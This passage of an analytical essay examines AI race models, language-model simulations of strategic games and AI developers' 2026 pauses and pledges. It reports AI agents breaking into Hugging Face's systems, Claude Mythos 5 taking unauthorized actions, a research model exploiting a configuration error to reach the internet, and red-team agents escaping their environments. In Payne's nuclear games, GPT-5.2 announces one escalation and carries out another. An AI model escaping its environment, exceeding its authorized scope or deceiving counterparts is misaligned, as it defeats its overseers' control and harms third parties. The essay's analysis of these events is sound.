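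|---|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary model | 99.2 | 98.0 | 1.9 |
| People | 64 | 56 | 56 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, technology framing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5 nano | 12 | 15 | 15 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 58 | 50 | 57 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100 | 72 | 54 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100 | 80 | 70 |

Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, never chose Unsafe at any level of risk when the instructions described a technology race. When the researchers changed the story but kept exactly the same rules, it chose Unsafe between 0 and about 33 percent of the time, depending on the story.

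Its choices reveal little about strategy, because it couldn't follow the game. In a separate test, it recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22 percent of the time. The researchers also replaced the words for safe and unsafe with the letters P and Q. Six of the stories led to different play than an abstract description of the game did when P meant safe, but none did when Q meant safe.

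Other models did respond to risk. Gemini 3 Flash almost halved its unsafe play between the lowest and highest risk. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe nearly always at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest. That is close to the evolutionary model's prediction and very different from what people did. The samples are small (ten races per risk level for most models), but the models differed from one another far more than the human groups did.

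A language model can also match people's average behavior while following a different rule. Over the first five rounds, GPT-5.4 nano chose Unsafe 54 percent of the time and people 56 percent. In statistical models trained to predict each group's next choice, the rival's previous move carried 48 percent of the predictive weight for people but only 7 percent for GPT-5.4 nano. A modeler who substituted GPT-5.4 nano for people because the averages matched would probably mispredict how people respond when a rival speeds up.

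Instructions about character had an even larger effect. Telling a model that its executive was very willing to take risks, instead of very cautious, raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. A modeler could therefore make the race reckless or careful by changing a sentence in the instructions. Among people, willingness to take risks, measured with real money before the race, was almost unrelated to unsafe play.

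### A deadline in a nuclear crisis

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each turn, both sides announced an intention and secretly chose an action that could differ from it. They chose from 30 options, which Payne scored from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war. Of the 21 games, nine were open-ended and 12 had a deadline.

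Payne recorded the highest escalation level that each model reached in each game. GPT-5.2's median was 175 in open-ended games, which corresponds to nuclear posturing, and 900 in games with a deadline, which is beyond a threat of strategic nuclear attack. Claude Sonnet 4's median was around 850 in both. A forecast of behavior under a deadline based only on open-ended games would have been accurate for Claude but far too low for GPT-5.2.

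The models made this mistake about each other. In one game, GPT-5.2 showed restraint for 18 turns. On the eighteenth, it announced an escalation of 350 but carried out one of only 80. Gemini pointed to GPT-5.2's habit of announcing more than it did and predicted that it would stop short of nuclear weapons. On the next and final turn, GPT-5.2 chose a nuclear campaign scored at 725, which a random accident built into the simulation raised to 1,000. Gemini had in effect fitted a decision rule to GPT-5.2's past behavior, and that rule no longer held.

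The deadline may not have caused the difference. Payne wrote deadlines into particular scenarios, so games with and without them also had different stories and stakes, and Payne acknowledges that the design can't fully separate these effects. The sample is also small. Against the other models, GPT-5.2 won none of its four open-ended games and six of its eight games with a deadline. If those six wins had fallen at random among the 12 games, there would be about a 3 percent chance of none being open-ended. Luck is therefore an unlikely explanation, but differences between the scenarios remain a possible one.

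The models also never chose any of the eight options involving a concession, even when they were losing. They sometimes reduced the violence, but no further than a return to the starting position. The games therefore contain no example of the concessions that rivals might have to make to agree on a slower race. The results would matter more directly if governments let such models advise them in a crisis, and Payne notes that defense ministries are exploring AI support for crisis decisions.

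### Do language-model agents escape the critique?

In *On the limits of agency in agent-based models*, Chopra, Kumar and colleagues (2025) present simulations with language models as a way to deal with the Lucas critique. An agent-based model simulates many individuals who affect each other. The modeler usually gives them rules that stay the same after a policy change, even if real people would adapt. A language model can instead choose each individual's actions based on a description of the new situation. In Lucas's consumption example, the modeler could tell the simulated household that the extra dollar will come every year.

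Chopra and colleagues simulated 8.4 million New Yorkers during the COVID-19 pandemic. They gave GPT-3.5 a person's age, sex and income, along with the number of local cases, any stimulus payment and how long the pandemic had lasted, and asked whether that person would stay at home and whether they would work. They asked about each type of person instead of each individual, so in one test about 400 queries could cover the whole city. The simulation forecast unemployment with a mean squared error of about 25, compared with 41 for agents with fixed rules. When they told the agents that the pandemic had lasted 30 weeks longer, fewer isolated and the simulated outbreak got worse.

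This is an advantage over a fixed rule, but only part of the simulation adapts. The numbers that turn people's decisions into infections and unemployment come from past data and stay fixed. GPT-3.5's training data may also have included accounts of the events it was used to forecast. Chopra and colleagues list this kind of contamination as an open problem, along with inconsistent and biased answers.

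A language model's fresh reasoning also depends on text that people wrote before the change. Horton, Filippas and Manning (2026), in *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, defend such simulations by arguing that this text contains countless examples of people deciding what to buy, whom to hire and how to bargain. A model may have learned from these examples how people respond to incentives in general, and that knowledge would carry over to new situations better than a fitted spending rule. But Horton and colleagues also say that accuracy in a new setting can't be guaranteed without a correct causal model, and that simulations deserve more trust where the training text covers similar situations well.

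Nobody has written from experience about running a company on the verge of a decisive AI advantage. The available writing is speculation, fiction and game theory, including the race models themselves. A language model trained on Tan or Armstrong and colleagues might race in a simulation because rational players race in their game-theory models. A modeler could then mistake the simulation's result for independent support for the theory.

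Sensitivity to wording makes this worse. Horton and colleagues asked 43 language models to play an employer choosing between two applicants for a dishwashing job, with and without a minimum wage. With the minimum wage, the models hired workers with about one more month of experience on average. When the instructions also mentioned the typical wage for the job, the effect was about three months. Real employers might care about the typical wage too, so the larger effect isn't necessarily an error. A modeler can compare both versions with a field experiment on real employers, but there is no such experiment for AI developers near a threshold.

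Horton and colleagues suggest a more careful method. The modeler gives agents explicit motives from economic theory, such as caring only about their own payoff or only about equality, then finds the mix of agents that best matches people in one game and tests that mix on a related game. For AI races, this could mean matching agents to the people who raced for £2, using them to predict play for £6, and then running the £6 race with people.

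If the prediction succeeded, it would give some reason to trust the agents' response to a larger prize, but it would not show what AI developers believe. To simulate a race near the threshold, the modeler has to specify in the instructions how likely a decisive advantage is (q) and how much it is worth (W), and present behavior leaves both uncertain.

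## Have AI developers and governments already changed their behavior?

AI developers changed some of their behavior in 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped part of their training for weeks, which neither had announced doing before, and Anthropic later delayed its next model without an accident prompting it. But training soon resumed, new models kept coming out, and the United States passed no law to slow the companies down. These events partly test whether decision rules stay fixed as the stakes rise. The result is ambiguous because a company following the same rule can act differently when something happens for the first time.

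### Promises about situations not yet reached

Past conduct can't show what a company would do in a situation it has never faced, but the company can write down what it intends to do. Leading developers publish safety frameworks that say what precautions they will take if their models reach certain dangerous capabilities. In a race model, a framework resembles the part of the decision rule that Fudenberg and Koh's firms act on only after they reach the threshold.

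In April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, adding that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, and would announce any adjustment publicly.

Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, a critical blog post, says the company replaced the pledge with "Frontier Safety Roadmaps", goals that it publishes and grades itself against. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead." Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge*, quoting Axios, reports that Anthropic would now hold back a dangerous model only while it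 believed it had a significant lead.

A modeler who had treated the old pledge as invariant would have been wrong before any model tested it. Kaplan attributes the new rule to faster competitors, which fits Lucas's argument. But Anthropic may always have intended to keep the pledge only while its rivals were behind, and merely written the condition down in February. An outsider could not have distinguished that intention from an unconditional one earlier, because both required the same conduct until a rival caught up.

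OpenAI and Anthropic now both had rules that depended on their rivals, so one careless release could loosen safeguards elsewhere. Suppose a third company matched Anthropic's best model and released its own with few precautions. OpenAI could invoke its clause, and Anthropic, with no significant lead, would no longer have to hold back. A model calibrated only on years when the leading developers took similar precautions would have no data on these responses.

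By June, Anthropic had also said it would slow down if every rival did. An analysis from Fudan University describes this as a collective pause that would require verification and the participation of laboratories in both the United States and China, and interprets the pledge as part of a long effort to position the company. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* calls it "a pledge that never has to be kept, because one of them never will." The pledge reveals little about Anthropic's intentions, because a firm that wanted joint restraint would make it and so would a firm that expected its rivals to refuse.

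Anthropic did not act less cautiously when it weakened its promise in February. Tech Trenches recounts that Amodei, its chief executive, wrote in October that the company had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up much of a several-month lead. A modeler who relied on the frameworks alone would have expected less restraint after February and missed the four-month delay.

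### Training stops after agents escape

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI immediately paused the use of its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools to reach the internet, as it explained in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026). For two weeks, it also stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on the latest models it intended to release. On August 18, its largest planned run was still on hold.

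Anthropic reported two incidents of its own in late July, including one in which its model Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions. It then paused some training of unreleased models for several weeks, Nolan reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026). The company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams stopped developing new features, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

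A forecast fitted to the companies' earlier conduct would have given these pauses very little chance. In the 14 quarters from the start of 2023 to the middle of 2026, neither company announced a pause in training. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate the chance of something that has not yet happened, gives 1/(14 + 2), or about 6 percent, for a pause by a given company in the next quarter. If the companies had acted independently, the chance that both would pause in that quarter would have been about 0.4 percent. They did not, since both were responding to models that had acted outside their limits, but the modeler had no earlier incidents of that kind to use in predicting their response.

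Someone who had read OpenAI's Preparedness Framework would have predicted the company's behavior better than a race model calibrated on its earlier behavior. Under the April 2025 version, OpenAI was to halt development of any model at the "Critical" level of danger until it had specified adequate safeguards. On August 7, OpenAI concluded that its upcoming model Astra might have reached that level in cybersecurity, and it later confirmed the rating. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that the rating means the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. In mid-August, much of the work on Astra was still on hold and could not resume until it met stricter security requirements.

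Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described the company as following a rule it had always had. He wrote that "we always said we would take action" if capabilities outstripped safety, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). On that account, only the situation was new. OpenAI also told reporters that its measures were not simply a reaction to the break-in, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

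The timing supports Altman only in part. OpenAI imposed its first restrictions right after the break-in, before it had concluded that Astra might be Critical. It also said it needed a broader approach than its existing framework, which it promised to revise. The break-in and the evidence about Astra came within weeks of each other, so it is impossible to tell from the August pause which of them alone would have been enough to cause it.

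OpenAI's next pause began in September, when it stopped training its most capable models because a research model had used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI then had teams of AI agents try to escape from their restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found and resumed training on October 1, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The pause lasted 11 days, as The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports.

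OpenAI's pause looks like a repair, since it lasted about as long as the company needed to find and close the security holes. If OpenAI had concluded that the race itself was too dangerous, better network security would have been a poor reason to resume.

Short pauses can add up to pacing if they happen often enough. The two-week and 11-day pauses together took up 25 of the roughly 130 days between the discovery of the break-in and the end of November. If OpenAI had made no progress during the pauses and gone at full speed the rest of the time, its average speed would have been about 81 percent of full speed. The actual average was probably higher, since other research continued. Whether that counts as pacing depends on how fast safety work advances relative to capability work at full speed, which nobody has measured. An average of 81 percent would be slow enough if safety work advances at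 81 percent of that speed, but not if it advances at, say, 30 percent.

OpenAI stopped work after damage that fell largely on another company, Hugging Face. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, a disaster matters to a firm only because it ends that firm's profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms could sustain pacing more easily if they also counted losses to society. OpenAI may have cared about the damage itself or only about its own reputation and legal position, but either motive would lead it to slow down at a lower level of danger than the model implies.

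Costs help distinguish these pauses from mere statements. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research", and monitoring now adds roughly 20 percent to the cost of the computing it covers. If half the computing in a training run goes into generating the model's outputs, and OpenAI monitors all of that half, the run costs about 10 percent more. That cost continues after a pause ends, so it is better evidence of a lasting change than the pause is. The cost of investigating the break-in was trivial for a leading AI company. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) cites experts who say the computing for the investigation probably cost $4 million to $15 million.

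Developers can also show more restraint than their statements suggest. In mid-August, Anthropic said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its latest report. Two weeks later it disclosed that it had paused some training after the July incidents, and part of that pause had probably happened before the mid-August statement. Anyone relying on the first statement would have thought Anthropic and OpenAI were taking opposite approaches when they were doing much the same thing.

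### A delay with no accident behind it

On November 30, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he says that Anthropic has delayed its next model's pretraining, the first large stage of training, from November to January. The company wanted more time to protect the model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned) and to improve its alignment. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that, according to Amodei, no safety or security incident prompted the delay, and he would extend it if necessary.

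The August and September pauses fit the rule that companies stop after an accident and restart once they have fixed the cause. That rule would have predicted no delay in November. Anthropic's February policy also did not require one if the company lacked a significant lead, and Amodei writes that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If his account is accurate, the November delay is the best evidence so far that a leading developer is acting on a new rule.

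Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. In Gan's model, each month of lead multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by e^0.075, so a six-week delay (1.4 months) multiplies them by about 0.90. For a lab that started level, the chance of winning would fall from 50 to about 47 percent. If Amodei thinks the delay lowers that chance to 40 percent, he must believe that a lead matters about four times as much as Gan assumed. His remark might therefore help a modeler estimate how labs value a lead, but only if "very substantial" is given a number.

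Outsiders can't check the delay directly because, as Tech Trenches points out, they never saw the original November date and won't see when pretraining begins. But Anthropic had already disclosed the delay in a prospectus, filed on October 26 before it sold shares to the public. The prospectus said the company had put off training a new base model for more than a month to protect the weights from theft. A false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, so even a critic like Tech Trenches believes that Anthropic changed its schedule in some way.

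The prospectus makes the delay more credible, but it also makes the motive less clear. Anthropic gives two reasons, preventing theft of the model and improving its alignment, and doesn't say how much of the six weeks each accounts for. A company that planned to race would also want to prevent theft, since a stolen model would hand its lead to a rival. Delaying for alignment is closer to what race modelers mean by restraint, though it could also have a commercial motive, because a poorly aligned model is a worse product.

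Anthropic also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, mainly from the teams responsible for reinforcement learning, pretraining and running its models, and is moving more than 100 others, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Unlike publishing an essay, reassigning people who build capabilities takes labor away from that work. But the article also reports that smaller research projects continued during the delay. These may let Anthropic recover some of the six weeks later.

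Anthropic is also trying out a waiting period. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research meant to make future models more capable. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. The waiting period is meant to limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves without human guidance.

The slowdown from such a rule depends on how fast development already is. The table shows how much a waiting period would slow the arrival of new model generations, assuming developers do no useful work on the next generation during the wait.

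| Time to develop a generation without a wait | Slowdown from 14 days | Slowdown from 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 360 days | 4% | 20% |
| 90 days | 13% | 50% |
| 30 days | 32% | 75% |

A 14-day wait slows a company very little when each generation of models takes most of a year to develop. If AI shortened development to a month, the same wait would slow the company by about a third, just when a lead might be most valuable. Anthropic's compliance now is therefore weak evidence that it would comply near the threshold.

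### Asking for rules

Developers have talked about slowing down far more than they have slowed down. In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), and more signed later. The letter asks the U.S. government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The signatories included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Kaplan, who had defended Anthropic's decision to drop its pledge. His two positions are consistent, since the letter describes intense pressure on each company not to slow down alone.

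On September 12, Amodei called for independent evaluators inside AI companies, for governments and industry to govern the pace of AI together, and for coordination with China. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. On November 30, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed British prime minister Andy Burnham's call for a global pact to keep humans in control, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article.

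The executives' appeals for regulation don't help much in predicting what their companies will do without it. In Fudenberg and Koh's worked case, both firms prefer joint pacing to joint racing, so a firm that intends to race if its rival does would still welcome a rule that bound them both. The appeals are some evidence that these executives see danger in racing, unless they have another reason to want regulation.

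David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture" because large companies can absorb the fixed costs of compliance more easily than small ones. The lottery contest shows how this could work. Each of n identical labs expects a profit of R/n² after paying for its effort, where R is the prize. If the prize is 21, each lab expects 2.3 when there are three labs and 5.25 when there are two. If regulation drove out the third lab, the other two would gain as long as the regulation cost each of them less than about 2.9.

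Regulatory capture could explain the appeals, but it explains the delay less well. A company can lobby for regulation without a six-week delay, although a visible sacrifice might make its lobbying more persuasive. Amodei describes Anthropic's voluntary measures as first steps toward the legislation he wants.

A company risks more by letting in independent evaluators than by endorsing a slower pace, because evaluators may see trade secrets. Anthropic promised to give them access similar to an employee's, and OpenAI made a matching promise. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, says that the labs have let evaluators in but haven't granted everything they promised, partly because they have intellectual property to protect. If this one critic's judgment is right, the promises were sincere enough to produce some action but overstated what the companies would do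 when they faced the actual risk.

There was no new law to explain the companies' restraint, but they may have expected one. In August, Siegler (2026) mentioned a White House plan to vet frontier models before wide release in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* By late November, according to Lotz, the balance of power in Washington was about to shift and calls for restrictions were growing. A company that expects a rule next year may adopt part of it early, to influence the details or spread the cost.

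Publicity may explain some of the timing. Amodei's second essay appeared 11 days after Anthropic's shares began trading, and Tech Trenches notes that the shares rose about 7 percent on the morning it appeared. Index funds also had to buy the shares that day, so the essay's effect is impossible to isolate. But publicity can't be the whole reason for the delay, because the company had described the delay among the risks to investors a month earlier.

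Lucas's explanation is that the companies changed their behavior because their beliefs changed. Some direct evidence supports this. The July letter says the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly think their strongest internal models are no longer safe to release. Accidents may have caused part of that change in beliefs, so the two explanations don't always compete. After an escape, a company might just fix its network, or it might conclude that powerful AI is closer and more dangerous than it had assumed.

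The explanations imply different behavior from now on.

| Explanation | What to expect if it is the main one |
|---|---|
| Repair after an accident | New pauses follow new escapes and end once the company has fixed the fault |
| A stable rule in a new situation | Pauses begin when a model reaches a danger level that the company named in advance, with or without an accident |
| Expected regulation | Voluntary measures fade if Congress seems unlikely to act |
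| Publicity | Companies announce delays when attention is most valuable, and the delays cost them little |
| Changed beliefs | Restraint or acceleration continues to grow as AI takes over more research, even without accidents or press attention |

### What carried on as before

A forecaster who extrapolated from past model releases would have done well. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's first essay, and two more models ten days before its shares began trading. OpenAI began releasing Astra in September, within days of confirming that the model was Critical. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that in November the company released GPT-6 Cyber, also rated Critical, to selected customers. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026),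 a blog post hostile to Amodei's plan.

The result of a stability test would therefore depend on what the modeler counted, because release dates changed little in 2026 while training schedules show a clear break. Releases lag behind training, so Anthropic's pretraining delay could not have affected its autumn releases, and any gap it causes will appear only in 2027. Spending lags too. It was still rising rapidly in 2026 under plans that companies had mostly made before the pauses.

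AI developers have held back some releases. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, cites the company's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra. The Wall Street Journal had reported in September that the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests. Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until it can detect misuse better.

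A company that holds back a finished model protects the public from misuse and gives up revenue, but it doesn't necessarily slow the race. It can still use the model internally, including to develop the next one, unless it restricts that too. Its rivals also know less about how far ahead it is, which makes pacing harder to sustain in Fudenberg and Koh's model. A modeler who counts every withheld release as restraint could therefore assume that it slows the race when it actually speeds it up.

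Companies also differ in how much they want to slow down. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote in August about the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals" (quoted in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026). If Meta kept racing while others slowed, a decision rule averaged across all developers would describe none of them. It would also miss the risk of Meta's progress leading the others to speed up again.

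### Washington and Beijing

The U.S. government's behavior has changed less than the companies'. Rendall and colleagues describe an administration determined to remove regulatory barriers to winning the race, and a president who declared, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" They also cite a *New York Times* article from September, after Amodei's first essay, in which Trump said that a smart president was all the country needed to rein in AI. A rule fitted to the government's earlier conduct would have correctly predicted no binding limits in the following months.

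In September, Trump signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls and outside auditors. In a race model, the accord changes what companies promise but not their payoff from breaking those promises. Ya Libnan reports that no law or real enforcement had followed by the end of November. The accord also sets no limit on speed, so it is poor evidence that the government has adopted a new rule about the pace of AI.

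The United States also agreed with China to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold further talks. A forecaster who relied on the rhetoric of rivalry might not have expected this. But using the channel does not require either side to give up any capability, and governments can share information about accidents while both continue at full speed. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963 and kept building missiles. The channel could affect the pace of AI development mainly by helping each side learn sooner when the other has had a scare.

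Some Americans justify developing AI quickly by saying that China is racing, but Rendall and colleagues conclude that China does not yet appear bent on reaching superintelligence first. They urge the United States to avoid provoking a race. Amodei says American developers are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A gap that small shows that China is competing, but we can't infer its goal from it. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a follower goes at full speed whether it intends to race forever or to slow down once it has caught up. Chinese developers would also want to close the gap if they cared only about ordinary customers.

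If Rendall and colleagues are right, a model fitted to China's present behavior could fail if US policy changes. In 2024, a commission that advises Congress proposed a Manhattan Project-style program to develop artificial general intelligence. If the United States adopted that proposal, Chinese leaders might take it as evidence that Washington expects a decisive advantage, and raise their estimate of the stakes. China's behavior could then change sharply even if its technology and goals stayed the same.
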